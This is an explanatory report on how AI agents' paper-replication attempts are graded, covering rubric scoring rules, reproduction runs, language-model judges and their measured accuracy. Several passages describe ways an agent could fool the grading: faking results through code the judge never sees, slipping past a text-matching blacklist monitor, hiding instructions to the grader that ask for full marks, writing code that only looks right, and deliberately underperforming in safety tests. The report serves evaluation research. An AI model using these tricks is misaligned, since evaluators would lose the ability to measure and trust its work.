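One remedy is to make some requirements compulsory. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 web-search tasks, uses a rule called gate-then-average. The rubric's writers mark some nodes as critical. If any critical child of a node scores less than 1, the node scores 0. If all of them score 1, the node's score is the average of its non-critical children's scores, or 1 if it has no non-critical children.

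The writers can also mark a node as sequential, which means an agent that fails one child gets no credit for any later ones. For example, if the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper gets no credit for the address.

Making Setup critical in the invented rubric and keeping the other weights would give a score of 55%, the weighted average of Methods and Results. If the submission failed one of its two setup leaves, that score would drop to 0, while the ordinary weighted average would drop only from 62.5% to 54.2%.

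That loss of partial credit is the main drawback of a gate. *PPT-Eval*, a benchmark for editing PowerPoint files, started with this rule but changed it because it often gave 0 to attempts that had made real progress. The new rule averages the critical children's scores and subtracts a penalty of up to 0.3 for failures among the non-critical ones, with a minimum score of 0. This works well for slides, where the non-critical items are mostly matters of style. It would work badly for a replication if the writers marked only Setup as critical. The invented submission would then score 86.5%, because failures in Methods and Results together could lower the score by at most 30 points.

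A threshold below 100% is a milder gate. The writers could give credit for Results only if Methods scores at least 80%. The invented submission scores 75% on Methods, so it would lose its 8.3 points for Results and end up with 54.2%. If it passed one more methods leaf, it would gain 12.5 points for the leaf and get the 8.3 back, for a total of 75%. A single verdict from a language model, which makes mistakes, would then move the score by almost 21 points. The writers would also have to justify choosing 80%.

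PaperBench has one gate of this kind, which gives a submission without reproduce.sh no credit for execution or results. *PAPERBENCHX* keeps failures as local as possible, so a submission with a missing output file loses credit only on the leaves that depend on that file. The evaluators test this by corrupting one input, metric or figure panel and checking that no unrelated leaf loses credit. They apply their 90% threshold for full success to the finished score, so a submission that falls short keeps its partial credit.

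### Dependency graphs

The dependency graphs that Starace and colleagues suggest for future rubrics would be more precise than gates, because a failed requirement would affect only the requirements that depend on it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), which predates PaperBench, already describes AI development tasks with pass-or-fail requirements and dependencies among them.

A graph still needs a rule for what happens when a prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues propose a discount. In the simplest case, a criterion with one prerequisite, the calculation is:

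adjusted score = criterion's own score × (q + (1 − q) × r)

Here q is the prerequisite's adjusted score and r is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails completely. The value of r is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. A criterion with several prerequisites gets one such factor for each. If r is 1 everywhere, the result is the ordinary weighted average. If r is 0 and every grade is pass or fail, each prerequisite is a strict gate, so a criterion gets no credit when any of its prerequisites fails.

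Suppose the passed Execution leaf in the invented rubric depends on the failed methods leaf. If the dependency is strong, the Execution leaf keeps a fifth of its 8.3 points and the total falls from 62.5% to 55.8%. The total would be 59.2% with a weak dependency and 54.2% with a strict gate.

Lv and colleagues compared these rules by using them to compute training rewards for two language models on medical, writing and legal tasks. For one model, the average final score was 66.4 with the ordinary weighted sum, 64.0 with strict gates and 72.6 with discounts. The rules ranked in the same order for the other model. Lv and colleagues suggest that strict gates did worst because the judge's grades are noisy, so a wrong verdict on a prerequisite can remove credit that the model deserved. The same risk applies to PaperBench, but the experiment tested which rule trains a better model, not which rule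 gives the most accurate score.

Discounts also remove some deserved credit. In 300 human-labelled cases, the discount rule kept 65% of the credit whose prerequisites were met, compared with 23% for strict gates. Losing deserved credit matters more in a benchmark score than in a training reward.

Someone also has to build the graph. The medical rubrics in the study had about 11 criteria each and almost as many links. Two annotators checked 180 links across the three kinds of task and found 91.7% valid, but they did not measure how many links were missing. At the same rates, an average PaperBench rubric of 416 leaves would need about 400 links, and about 33 would be wrong. The true number of links could well be higher, because a single result in a machine-learning paper may depend on the data, the model, the training code and the evaluation code. Wrong links do harm. On the medical tasks,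 a graph with randomly rearranged links gave slightly worse results than no graph.

A simpler option is to write each prerequisite into the text of the criterion that needs it and keep the ordinary weighted sum. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, this gave an average of 70.2 across both models, about halfway between 66.5 with the unmodified rubrics and 73.3 with the discount rule. In a replication rubric, this approach would put several requirements in one leaf, and the judge would need to see the source code to grade a result.

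For a benchmark, it may be best to keep the weighted average unchanged and use the graph only to explain it. The evaluators could report how many points came from leaves whose prerequisites had failed (8.3 of the 62.5 in the invented example). A wrong link in the graph would then make the explanation less accurate without changing any score.

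## Running the submission and grading each leaf

A replication score averages several hundred pass-or-fail grades, each based on what the judge can read. The evaluators run the submission before grading it because otherwise the judge could not tell whether the code had produced the results files the agent saved.

### The reproduction run

The evaluators delete any file that the agent has not committed to its code repository. They then run reproduce.sh on a fresh machine with the same type of graphics processor the agent had. The run produces a log, reproduce.log, and any tables and plots the code generates.

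The judge receives a results file only if it was last modified after the script started. An agent would gain nothing by typing the paper's numbers into a table and committing it, because that file would predate the run.

A submission could still fake its results by writing the published numbers to a new file during the run, since that file would have a valid date. The judge reads reproduce.sh for every leaf, so it might notice the numbers there. But it gets no other source code when grading a Result Match leaf, so it would not see them in a Python file that reproduce.sh calls. The submission would probably lose the leaves that cover the code, but it could keep the credit for the result. Starace and colleagues claim only that a separate run makes a replication more credible and exposes results that the agent hard-coded during its attempt.

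The agents' instructions allow the script to run for up to seven days. In the original experiments, the evaluators capped it at 12 hours, and every script finished within that limit, taking 5.5 minutes on average. That is very short for papers whose experiments involve training neural networks, so most scripts probably covered only a small part of the work or stopped early with an error.

### Checking for forbidden sources

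Running a submission on a fresh machine does not show where its code came from. An agent could download the original authors' repository, add a reproduce.sh and pass many leaves. Starace and colleagues therefore built a monitor that searches each agent's logs for addresses on the paper's blacklist. It saves each match with a few lines of context, and a person decides whether the agent used the site or only mentioned it.

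Ten of 646 runs (1.5%) were found to have violations and received a score of 0. The score tables for each model show that six of the ten came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, three from DeepSeek-R1 and one from GPT-4o. The check takes little compute, but it only matches text, so an agent that found the same code at an address missing from the blacklist would get past it.

### What the judge reads for each leaf

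PaperBench's judge, SimpleJudge, grades each leaf in a separate prompt. The leaf's type determines which files that prompt can include.

| Files | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| README and other documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source code | Yes | Yes | No |
| reproduce.sh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| reproduce.log | No | Yes | Yes |
| Results from the reproduction run | No | No | Yes |

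For a Code Development leaf, the judge reads the code to assess whether it is correct, with no record of whether it crashed. For an Execution leaf, the judge also gets the log. The log might show that an evaluation finished, and the source code shows what the program evaluated.

The judge can read the README for all three types. The agent writes this file and is told to describe what it achieved, so the judge reads the agent's own account of its success along with the evidence.

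Before grading, a program removes files that are unlikely to help. For Code Development and Execution leaves, it keeps source code, documentation and configuration files, and drops folders of installed software. For Result Match leaves, it keeps documentation and new text files that probably contain tables, such as CSV and JSON files. This filter leaves out images, so an agent that saved its main result only as a graph could fail the leaf even if the graph was correct. The instructions to agents do not mention this, although their toy example saves its count of r's in a CSV file.

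The remaining files may still be too long for the judge, a language model that can read only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. If the files fit within that limit with 10,000 tokens to spare, the judge gets all of them. If not, the model first receives the paper, the addendum, the leaf and a list of the submission's file names, and ranks the files by relevance. The program then adds the ten highest-ranked files to the grading prompt, or fewer if ten don't fit.

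The model ranks the files by name alone, because it has not yet seen their contents. It will probably find a reward calculation in encoder.py, but it may miss one in utils2.py. The grading prompt makes such a mistake worse by stating that the judge has received all the files from the submission, and that if something seems to be missing it should "assume that the attempt failed to produce it". After the ranking step, the judge may not have all the files, and correct code in the eleventh file would then fail. Longer submissions are more likely to exceed the limit, so the problem would tend to affect agents that write more code.

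### The prompt and the verdict

The grading prompt begins with an instruction to the judge to treat the paper as the standard for a correct replication. It then includes the paper, the addendum, any judge-only addendum, the selected files, the script and, where the leaf's type allows it, the log. It ends with some of the rubric's earlier criteria, for context, and then the leaf to be graded and its type.

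Starace and colleagues say in their main text that the judge receives the full rubric, but in their appendix they say that it receives only the leaf's direct ancestors and the siblings that come before it. The appendix is probably the better guide, because it matches the prompt they print. That prompt mentions "the full grading rubric" and then introduces "some of the preceding criteria", which may explain why the two descriptions differ.

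The largest rubric has 2,551 nodes, and including all of them in every prompt would leave less room for the submission. A few ancestors are usually enough to make a leaf clear. For example, the leaf about sorting a reward into 32 bins makes sense once the prompt shows that it belongs to the encoder of the FRE model.

The judge must answer in three parts:

1. **Expectations.** It finds the relevant passages in the paper, describes what a correct solution would look like and lists what it will look for.
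2. **Comparison.** It goes through the files, names the ones it is discussing and compares them with those expectations.
3. **Verdict.** It gives a score of 0 or 1 and explains why.

For the 32-bin leaf, the judge might write that it expects the code to multiply the rescaled reward by 32, then find that the submission multiplies by 64 and give a 0. A person who disagreed could see whether the judge had misread the paper, misread the code or drawn the wrong conclusion from both.

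Stating the expectations first presumably makes it harder for the judge to adjust its standard to fit the submission. This only partly helps, because the submission's files come earlier in the prompt and the judge has already read them when it writes its expectations.

The prompt also requires the judge to be strict but to ignore anything outside the leaf's scope. The judge must give a score even if it is unsure, and should mention its doubts in the discussion. A second model, GPT-4o, then extracts the score and a short explanation from the answer, and records whether the answer contained a valid score.

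### What the grading cost

Starace and colleagues ran SimpleJudge on o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and estimated that it cost about $66 per submission at March 2025 prices. On average, the judge used about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens for each paper. For a rubric of average size, that is roughly 120,000 input tokens, 4,800 output tokens and 16 cents per leaf.

Nearly all of the judge's input is repeated, because it receives the paper and many of the same files again for every leaf. An expert would read the paper only once but would cost $1,200, assuming 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. SimpleJudge cost $830 per paper with o1, which was hardly more accurate than o3-mini.

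Grading one attempt at each of the 20 papers with o3-mini would cost $1,320. Running the agent would cost more, about $8,000 for o1 working 12 hours on each paper. PaperBench Code-Dev, the code-only variant, cuts the grading cost to about $10 per submission and doesn't require a GPU.

### Grading a whole branch at once

Grading merged branches instead of single leaves also saves money. Starace and colleagues merge a branch by joining the text of all its requirements into one long requirement, which the judge scores between 0 and 1.

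Cutting the FRE rubric at the model architecture node would reduce the 32-bin leaf to one sentence in a long description of the encoder, the decoder and the policy. The judge would read the paper and the files once to grade all of this, and might give the submission 0.7.

The test submission was an attempt to replicate *RICE*, a reinforcement-learning paper whose rubric has 361 leaves, and it was graded three times at each depth. Grading at depth 3 cut the cost to a tenth with little change in the score, so a submission that would otherwise cost $66 to grade would cost less than $7.

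One submission is very little evidence. A similar total also does not show that the judge graded each branch correctly, because a generous score in one branch can cancel out a harsh score in another. I would want to see branch scores on both good and bad submissions before using the method for anything important.

 

Broader requirements save money and writing time but require people to trust the judge more, and the experiment is a small test of this general trade-off. With a detailed rubric, the writers and the paper's author decide in advance what counts and the judge only checks facts, whereas with a broad one the judge also decides which omissions matter and how much credit to deduct for each. A developer who disagrees with a 0 on the 32-bin leaf can point to a line of code, but it is much harder to argue that a 0.7 for the whole architecture should have been 0.8. Starace and colleagues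 leave the question of how broad the requirements should be to later work.

### Replay with the network off

*PAPERBENCHX*, which covers fields such as photonics and chemistry, also reruns every submission before grading, but under stricter conditions. The evaluators reset the software environment, restore only the agent's submitted package, delete any results in it and block outgoing network connections. They also keep their own record of how long the script ran, how it ended and which source files it used.

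Blocking the network prevents a script from downloading the answer during the run. PaperBench allows downloads during the run, and even its toy script begins by installing Python from the internet. Machine-learning replications often need large datasets and trained models that would not fit in the repository, so PaperBench could block the network only if the evaluators first stored those files on the machine.

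The files from the replay become a fixed, read-only set of evidence. A submission that claims its simulation converged, meaning that further refinement would barely change the answer, must include a record of the convergence. A reported measurement needs both the raw output and the analysis that produced the number. The grader can use the agent's report to find evidence, but the report cannot make up for a missing file. PaperBench is less strict, since its judge reads the README and has no such rule in its prompt.

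In one of the public tasks, for example, the agent has to use a free program called Meep to simulate how light resonates in a layered grating. It must simulate a grating without slots and gratings with four different slot widths. Some leaves check that the simulated structure has six layers and that the slots go all the way through. Others check that the replay produced genuine Meep runs, with raw data and logs, or that the results satisfy the stated conditions for convergence. If two resonances overlap too much to tell apart, the agent must report them as unresolved and may not fill in the paper's values.

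The program that handles the fixed checks tests units, file formats and tolerances, and also whether values are finite and consistent with each other. On a task about coupling light into a chip, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had the highest modelling score of any system, 83.6%, but one stage of its simulation returned "not a number" instead of results. A program can catch this error every time with almost no computation.

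GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, grades the remaining leaves, which need judgement. It is given the rubric, the replay evidence and the files from the expert's reference workflow, so it can compare the submission with a replication known to work. SimpleJudge has only the paper and the addenda to compare with. GPT-5.6 Sol also grades its own submissions, because it is one of the ten systems the benchmark tests, where it came fourth. Any bias could affect its grades on these leaves, but the fixed checks limit the effect on the overall score.

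If the evaluator cannot read a file because one of its tools broke, *PAPERBENCHX* withholds the grade until somebody fixes the problem. It gives a leaf 0 only when the submission is at fault. PaperBench's instruction to treat anything missing as a failure does not make this distinction.

The evaluators also test the grading with deliberately bad submissions. Some contain copied outputs, incomplete simulation logs or results saved before the replay. Others hide instructions to the grader in a report or log, such as a request for full marks, to check that such text cannot change the rubric or override a fixed check. SimpleJudge could face the same attack because it puts the agent's files straight into its prompt, but Starace and colleagues left adversarial testing to future work.

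### How much the evidence matters

All of these choices affect what the judge sees without changing the rubric. The best measurement of how much they matter comes from *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which studied rubrics for a different kind of task: spreadsheet work, such as building a financial model or finding the errors in one. Its system writes a rubric, tries it on attempts at the task, and revises criteria that miss real differences between attempts or penalise valid solutions.

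A spreadsheet cell with a formula normally stores both the formula and its latest result, but the AI systems had saved their files without the results. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, could therefore see that a cell added up three others but couldn't see the total. Hasanbeig and colleagues graded 242 spreadsheets by GPT-6 Astra in this state, then used the same rubrics and judge to grade copies that Excel had recalculated. They repeated each grading three times.

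When the judge graded the original files with the finished RubricCraft rubrics, its pass-or-fail verdict changed between repetitions on 16.5% of the spreadsheets. Recalculating the files reduced this to 9.1%. It also lowered the false-pass rate by 16 to 18 percentage points across three versions of the rubrics. A false pass means the judge accepted a spreadsheet in which fewer than 80% of the cells that matter were correct.

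One spreadsheet modelled a bond and treated the whole final payment of $15,900 as interest, which produced a gain of $15,825 instead of $825. When the judge saw only the formulas, it concluded that the spreadsheet had separated principal from interest correctly and gave it 4 out of 4. The judge identified both errors and gave 2.7 on the same rubric when it was shown the computed values.

The choice of rubric had about as large an effect. On the recalculated files, the judge wrongly passed 32.1% of the bad spreadsheets with the finished RubricCraft rubrics and 47.3% with rubrics a model wrote from the task alone, a difference of 15 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because RubricCraft's rubric writer could also see how the correct spreadsheet differed from the starting file. Some of the supposedly correct spreadsheets also contained errors, so a few of the passes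 counted as wrong may have been right.

The better evidence from recalculation helped some rubrics more than others. For rubrics written from the task alone, it made no measurable difference to how often the verdict changed. Hasanbeig and colleagues do not establish why, but a vague criterion may leave the judge just as unsure with the numbers as without them.

A replication submission that hasn't been run is like a spreadsheet without computed values. The judge can read the instructions but has to work out what they would produce. The reproduction run supplies those results for the Execution and Result Match leaves. For Code Development leaves, the judge still has only the code, and if the submission is long, it may have only ten of the files. The effect of missing information on grades could be larger or smaller in PaperBench than in spreadsheets. Evaluators could measure it by grading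 the same submissions with different selections of files, which would take far less work than rewriting the rubrics.

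## Checking the judge against human graders

A judge can give a convincing explanation for a wrong grade. To find out how often this happens, we have to compare the judge's grades with those of people who know the paper and have graded the same leaves. Starace and colleagues built a small dataset, JudgeEval, for this purpose.

### Precision, recall and F1

A judge can make two kinds of mistake on a pass-or-fail leaf. A false pass gives credit for a requirement that the submission doesn't meet, and a false fail withholds credit for one that it does meet. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are correct. Recall is the share of the met leaves that the judge passes. The F1 score combines them:

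F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a submission has 100 leaves and experts find that it meets 20 of them. The judge passes 25 leaves, and 15 of those passes are correct. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 0.67. Its accuracy, the share of all leaves that it grades correctly, is 85%. Accuracy is higher because most of the leaves are unmet and the judge correctly fails most of those. A judge that failed every leaf would be 80% accurate but would identify none of the met requirements.

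F1 does not show how far off the replication score is. If the leaves have equal weights, the judge in the example gives a score of 25% when the true score is 20%, because its 10 false passes outnumber its 5 false fails. With 10 of each, the score would be correct even though a fifth of the grades were wrong.

### The 2025 results

JudgeEval contains partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. Some are new code, and others are modified versions of the original authors' repositories. Starace and colleagues graded each rubric leaf by hand, then ran SimpleJudge on the same submissions with five OpenAI models. The F1 scores below are averages over the papers.

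| Judge model | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | All leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| o1-mini | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| o1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

o3-mini and o1 both score well above the 0.49 for random marking, and Starace and colleagues concluded that o3-mini was a reasonable stand-in for a human judge, though less accurate than an expert. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably do better. But anyone who grades with a newer judge has to test it before quoting an accuracy figure, because the 0.83 applies only to o3-mini with SimpleJudge's prompts and file selection.

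The judge did best on Result Match leaves, perhaps because it often only has to find a number in a table or detect that the table is missing. Even GPT-4o-mini, which was barely better than chance on Execution leaves, reached 0.78 on Result Match. But the 0.94 for o3-mini is probably based on few leaves, since *RICE*, one of the papers in JudgeEval, has only 13 Result Match leaves.

The judge grades Code Development leaves from the code alone. These were the hardest to grade, and o3-mini's F1 on them was 0.72, which Starace and colleagues consider acceptable for tracking progress. But agents earned most of their credit on these leaves, so the published replication scores depended mostly on the judge's least reliable grades. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main experiment, scored 35.4% on Code Development leaves and under 2% on each of the other types. PaperBench Code-Dev uses only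 Code Development leaves, so 0.72 is the relevant F1 for that benchmark.

### What an error rate does to a score

An illustration with assumed figures shows how such errors affect the final number. Suppose a judge is right 84% of the time on met leaves and also on unmet ones. It then passes 84% of the met leaves and 16% of the unmet ones. If all leaves have the same weight and the submission really meets a share p of them, then:

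expected score = 0.84p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.68p

A submission with a true score of 20% would get 29.6% from the judge on average. Of this, 16.8 points are for requirements that the submission met, and 12.8 are for requirements that it didn't. A submission with a true score of 80% would get 70.4%, because the judge has more met requirements to fail by mistake. Every score moves towards 50%, and the difference between these two submissions shrinks from 60 points to 40.8. A perfect replication would get 84% on average.

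The judge also makes random errors, which differ from one grading to the next. With 416 equally weighted leaves, the average number in a PaperBench rubric, and independent errors, their standard deviation is:

√(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 416) = 0.018, or about 1.8 points

Most gradings of the 20% submission would therefore fall between 26% and 33%. Someone who graded it ten times would see similar scores, because random errors on the many leaves mostly cancel, and might trust them even though they average almost 10 points too high. Averaging over 20 such papers would reduce the random error to 0.4 points but leave the 9.6-point bias unchanged.

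The 1.8-point figure is also too low, because a judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge that overlooks one important file may wrongly fail every leaf that depends on it. If errors came in blocks of 16 leaves, the 416 leaves would behave like 26 independent ones, and the random error would be 7.2 points. The leaves' unequal weights increase the error further.

A team that knew both error rates could invert the formula to recover the 20% from the 29.6%. This works only if the rates hold for the submission in question, and PaperBench's results show that they can vary a lot. As an agent, o3-mini had an average replication score of 2.6%, which is lower than a judge that passed 16% of unmet leaves could produce. The average is that low partly because submissions without reproduce.sh get zero for execution and results. The judge must also have failed far more than 84% of the unmet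 leaves in o3-mini's submissions, presumably because missing code is easy to spot.

### What JudgeEval leaves open

Five papers are a small sample, even with a few hundred leaves between them. Leaves from one submission share the same code and style, and often the same faults, so they are not independent tests of the judge. Starace and colleagues accept that o1's apparent advantage over o3-mini on two of the leaf types may be noise.

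The JudgeEval submissions also probably meet more of their rubrics than typical agent submissions do. A judge that marks leaves at random has a precision equal to the share of leaves that are actually met. The random baseline's precision on JudgeEval was 0.49, so about half of the leaves were met if Starace and colleagues calculated precision for met leaves, as is usual. By comparison, the agents in their main experiment had average replication scores between 2.6% and 21.0%.

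F1 depends on the share of leaves that are met. The judge in the illustration has an F1 of 0.84 when half of the leaves are met. When only 20% are met, its precision falls to 57% and its F1 to 0.68, even though its error rates on met and unmet leaves are the same as before. The error rates may also change between submissions. A judge may make fewer errors on a nearly empty repository than it did on JudgeEval, and more on a long one full of plausible code.

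JudgeEval treats the human grades as correct, but Starace and colleagues do not report how often two experts gave the same leaf the same grade. Experts could disagree on some leaves, for example about whether a trend has held within a reasonable margin of error. An accuracy of 83% would be close to the best any judge could score if experts agreed on only 88% of leaves, but it would leave a lot of room to improve if they agreed on 99%. Some of the judge's recorded mistakes could also be mistakes by the human grader.

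### Comparisons with people in later benchmarks

*PAPERBENCHX* reports no rate of agreement between human graders and its judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it has no figure that could replace JudgeEval's. The experts' trial scoring of prepared workflows would expose a judge that accepted nonsense. It is weaker evidence about how the judge grades the agents' own submissions, where partial successes are common and more cases are borderline.

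*RECLAIM*, the benchmark on reproducing the claims of machine-learning papers, has the largest comparison on real agent runs. Three people divided up all 396 runs that started and scored them without seeing the score from the language model that audits the runs. The auditor's verdicts on whether a result had been reproduced agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82. *RECLAIM* compares this with PaperBench's 0.83, but PaperBench's figure measures agreement on single leaves rather than on whether results were reproduced. Because only one person scored each run, *RECLAIM* cannot show how often two people would have agreed.

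Language model judges seem to agree less with human graders when the agent has only the paper to work from. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) compares a language model's scores with those of subject experts on 40 runs. The two gave the same score on 10 of the 15 runs that started from the paper alone. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.592 on those runs and 0.698 on 13 runs that started from existing research artifacts. The researchers expected lower agreement on the paper-only runs because working from a paper involves more gaps to fill and more ambiguous decisions about partial credit.

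Across the 15 runs, the model's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.6 points, and its average score was also 0.6 points lower, so it must have given the lower score in all five disagreements. According to the researchers, it applied the rubric more strictly than the experts when exact outputs or details of the method were missing. The direction of these errors is more worrying than their number, because a judge like this would understate what agents can do, and grading more runs would not correct the bias.

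Another comparison tests whether the rubric helps. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) had people rank replication attempts and compared their rankings with those of two judges built on the same model. One judge had a rubric for each task, and the other had a fixed prompt similar to the instructions for the human participants. The human rankings correlated better with the rubric judge's, although the two still disagreed on several tasks. This suggests that task-specific criteria improve grading, at least for ranking. It is weaker evidence on whether a score of 60% means that the agent replicated 60% of the work.

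The choice of judge model matters too. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) covers studies in the social and behavioural sciences and includes human grades for 128 checkpoints in the design, execution and interpretation of replications. GPT-4o's and GPT-5's judgments correlated at only 0.403. The researchers kept GPT-4o as the main judge and used GPT-5 as a check. A team that switched to a newer judge halfway through a study could mistake the resulting change in scores for a change in the agents' performance.

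### Consistent grades can still be wrong

Grading is repeatable if grading the same submission again gives the same result, and valid if that result is correct. Repeatability is much cheaper to measure because it doesn't require human experts, and benchmark papers often report it in detail.

A judge's marks can be stable across repetitions and still be useless for telling good answers from bad ones. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which language models graded answers to Taiwanese national examinations. On questions whose publishers gave no scoring criteria, the judges gave nearly every answer the same mark, and their marks varied less between repetitions than on any other group of questions. Lin points out that a judge that gives everything 0.85 is very stable.

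Two biology benchmarks measured both properties on the same runs. In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents raw single-cell data and asked for a scientific conclusion. A program checked the final answer, and four language-model judges scored the agent's work against a rubric. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* used the same design for data on where cells lie in tissue.

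| | Single-cell biology | Spatial biology |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between two judges | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mean difference between two judges' scores | 7.6 points | 6.2 points |
| Mean rubric score, correct final answer | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Mean rubric score, wrong final answer | 58.7% | 45.8% |
| Chance that a correct run outscores a wrong one | 77% | 79% |

The judges agreed closely with one another, and their scores were loosely related to whether the final answer was correct. A correct run would outscore a wrong one a little more than three times out of four. But in the single-cell benchmark, only 47 of the 106 runs in the top tenth of rubric scores had the right answer, and runs with wrong answers averaged 58.7%. Diks and colleagues use the rubric scores to diagnose partial progress and say they are not calibrated measures of scientific correctness.

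Judging errors don't explain all of this gap. The rubrics are meant to reward an agent that does most of an analysis well but goes wrong at the end, and the program that checks the answers can reject a valid conclusion that the benchmark's writers did not foresee. The two studies also share a first author and a method, so their results are not fully independent. Still, the correlation of 0.90 between judges could not have predicted how loosely the scores followed the answers, because models that learned from similar text may well make the same mistakes.

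A better test is to change something that should change the grade. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports the usual measure of agreement, a rank correlation of 0.91 between judges built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 306 runs. The researchers also withdrew or flipped the evidence in the data that the agents analysed, without telling the judge that the data might have been edited. The judge's rating of whether an agent's results supported its answer changed when the evidence was withdrawn but not when it was flipped, a failure that comparing judges with each other would not have revealed.

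Repeatability is still worth measuring, because an unstable judge cannot be accurate every time. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had one model grade 510 rubric items five times each, and its five verdicts were unanimous on 99.2% of them. The researchers then collected 200 human gradings as a separate check. How much instability is acceptable depends on how the grades combine. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark on open research problems, passes a submission only if every relevant node passes, so one changed verdict can reverse the result, whereas it would usually move a weighted average very little. If a submission had 38 items that each changed as rarely as those in *SWE Atlas*, the chance that at least one changed over five gradings would still be about one in four.

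### Fixed and regenerated rubrics

Repeating the grading with the same rubric doesn't show how much scores would vary with a different rubric. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, measured both kinds of variation on 100 programming tasks. An agent reads the original code and writes a rubric, and a judge then uses it to score proposed changes, called patches, without running them.

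When the judge graded four patches per task five times with a fixed rubric, the scores for a patch had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Gerek and colleagues then had the agent write three separate rubrics for each task, and the standard deviation between rubrics was 8.1 points. The rankings of the patches also agreed less between rubrics (about 0.74) than between repeated gradings (0.96), on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

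The three sets of rubrics were about equally good at separating patches that passed the software's tests from patches that failed. But each set sampled the requirements differently, so an individual patch could score higher or lower depending on which set was used.

The 8.1-point figure does not apply to replications. An agent wrote the rubrics for patches, which had a median of 10 criteria, and nobody reviewed them with an author. A PaperBench rubric has hundreds of leaves and should vary less. PaperBench also keeps its rubrics fixed, so every agent faces the same one. But a score of 60% under one rubric could still be 55% or 65% under another equally valid rubric, and repeating the grading with the same rubric would not reveal the difference.

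Gerek and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the judge did before it answered. With more reasoning, the average score changed by over 10 points for 107 of the 400 patches, and the verdicts became less repeatable. They do not claim that either setting is more accurate. A report that names only the judge model therefore omits a setting that can change the scores.

### Submissions written to please a judge

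The judge's error rates, measured on ordinary submissions, may not hold once an agent or its developers start optimizing for the judge's score. This can happen even if nobody intends to cheat. If developers keep whichever version of an agent scores highest, they will sometimes pick one whose work the judge scores higher than it deserves.

Code Development leaves are the most vulnerable to code that only looks right, because the judge reads the code without seeing it run. A file can have the expected structure, names and comments and still not carry out the method. In principle, the other leaf types protect against this, since such code should not produce the paper's results. In the 2025 experiments, though, honest submissions also failed nearly all of the Execution and Result Match leaves, so a submission that only looked right would have had much the same pattern of grades as an honest but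 unfinished one.

Hiding the rubric from an agent helps only partly. The agent can't copy the wording of leaves it never sees, but it can guess from the paper that the rubric will cover the main method, the datasets and the headline comparison. SimpleJudge's prompt is also public, so a developer could use it to practise.

*RECLAIM* instructs its auditor to treat the agent's final report as a set of unverified claims. The auditor must trace every reported number to the execution that produced it and check that the run used the required data and settings. It records a violation if it finds a number copied from the paper, a constant typed into the code or a substitute for the required quantity. A separate program then sets the score to zero, so the auditor has no discretion over the penalty. This is more robust than asking a judge for an overall impression. However, the F1 of 0.82 comes from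 ordinary runs, so it does not show how well the auditor would detect an agent that had learned to evade it.

Judges can also be biased toward longer answers or toward the work of models from the same company. The second bias is a concern for PaperBench, where OpenAI's o3-mini graded several OpenAI agents, including itself. Lin found neither bias when judges had a full rubric with the official answer. When Lin removed both the criteria and the official answer, agreement between judges fell sharply and the average mark rose by 7.4% of full marks. Removing only the criteria made no measurable difference. A replication judge has the paper and a detailed rubric but usually no model solution, so Lin's results for examinations are only mildly reassuring.

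Starace and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that an agent might deliberately do badly. A system could have a reason to look less capable in a safety test. The judge would be right to give a poor submission a poor grade, so improving the judge would not solve this. Evaluators would need other evidence, such as the agent's logs or its performance on similar work.

### A procedure for validating a judge

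A team with its own rubric can check its judge with the following procedure, which combines the best parts of these studies and tests both accuracy and repeatability. The procedure mainly requires time from people who know the papers.

1. **Collect realistic submissions.** Use attempts by the agents that the judge will grade, from several papers and at several levels of quality. Add an empty submission and a replication that experts know to be good. Lin used blank and official answers in this way. The blank ones scored zero in all 432 gradings, and the official ones averaged 99% of full marks. If a known good replication scores badly, somebody should check the rubric before blaming the judge. Gerek and colleagues found that 47 of 500 accepted patches scored below 50% on their own rubrics.

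2. **Have two experts grade the same leaves.** They should work separately and should not see the judge's grades. Record how often they agree before they discuss their differences, because this shows how much accuracy one can reasonably expect from the judge. Then settle each disagreement and use the result as the correct grade. If a disagreement comes from unclear wording, rewrite the leaf and grade it again.

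3. **Grade enough leaves of each kind.** To estimate a false-pass rate of about 10% to within 4 points, with 95% confidence, the team needs around 216 unmet leaves. At the pace that Starace and colleagues assume for experts, 12 hours for a paper, this takes each expert about six hours. At 15 minutes per leaf, it takes 54 hours. The team should spread the leaves over many submissions, since errors within one submission tend to go together, and should include the leaves with the largest weights.

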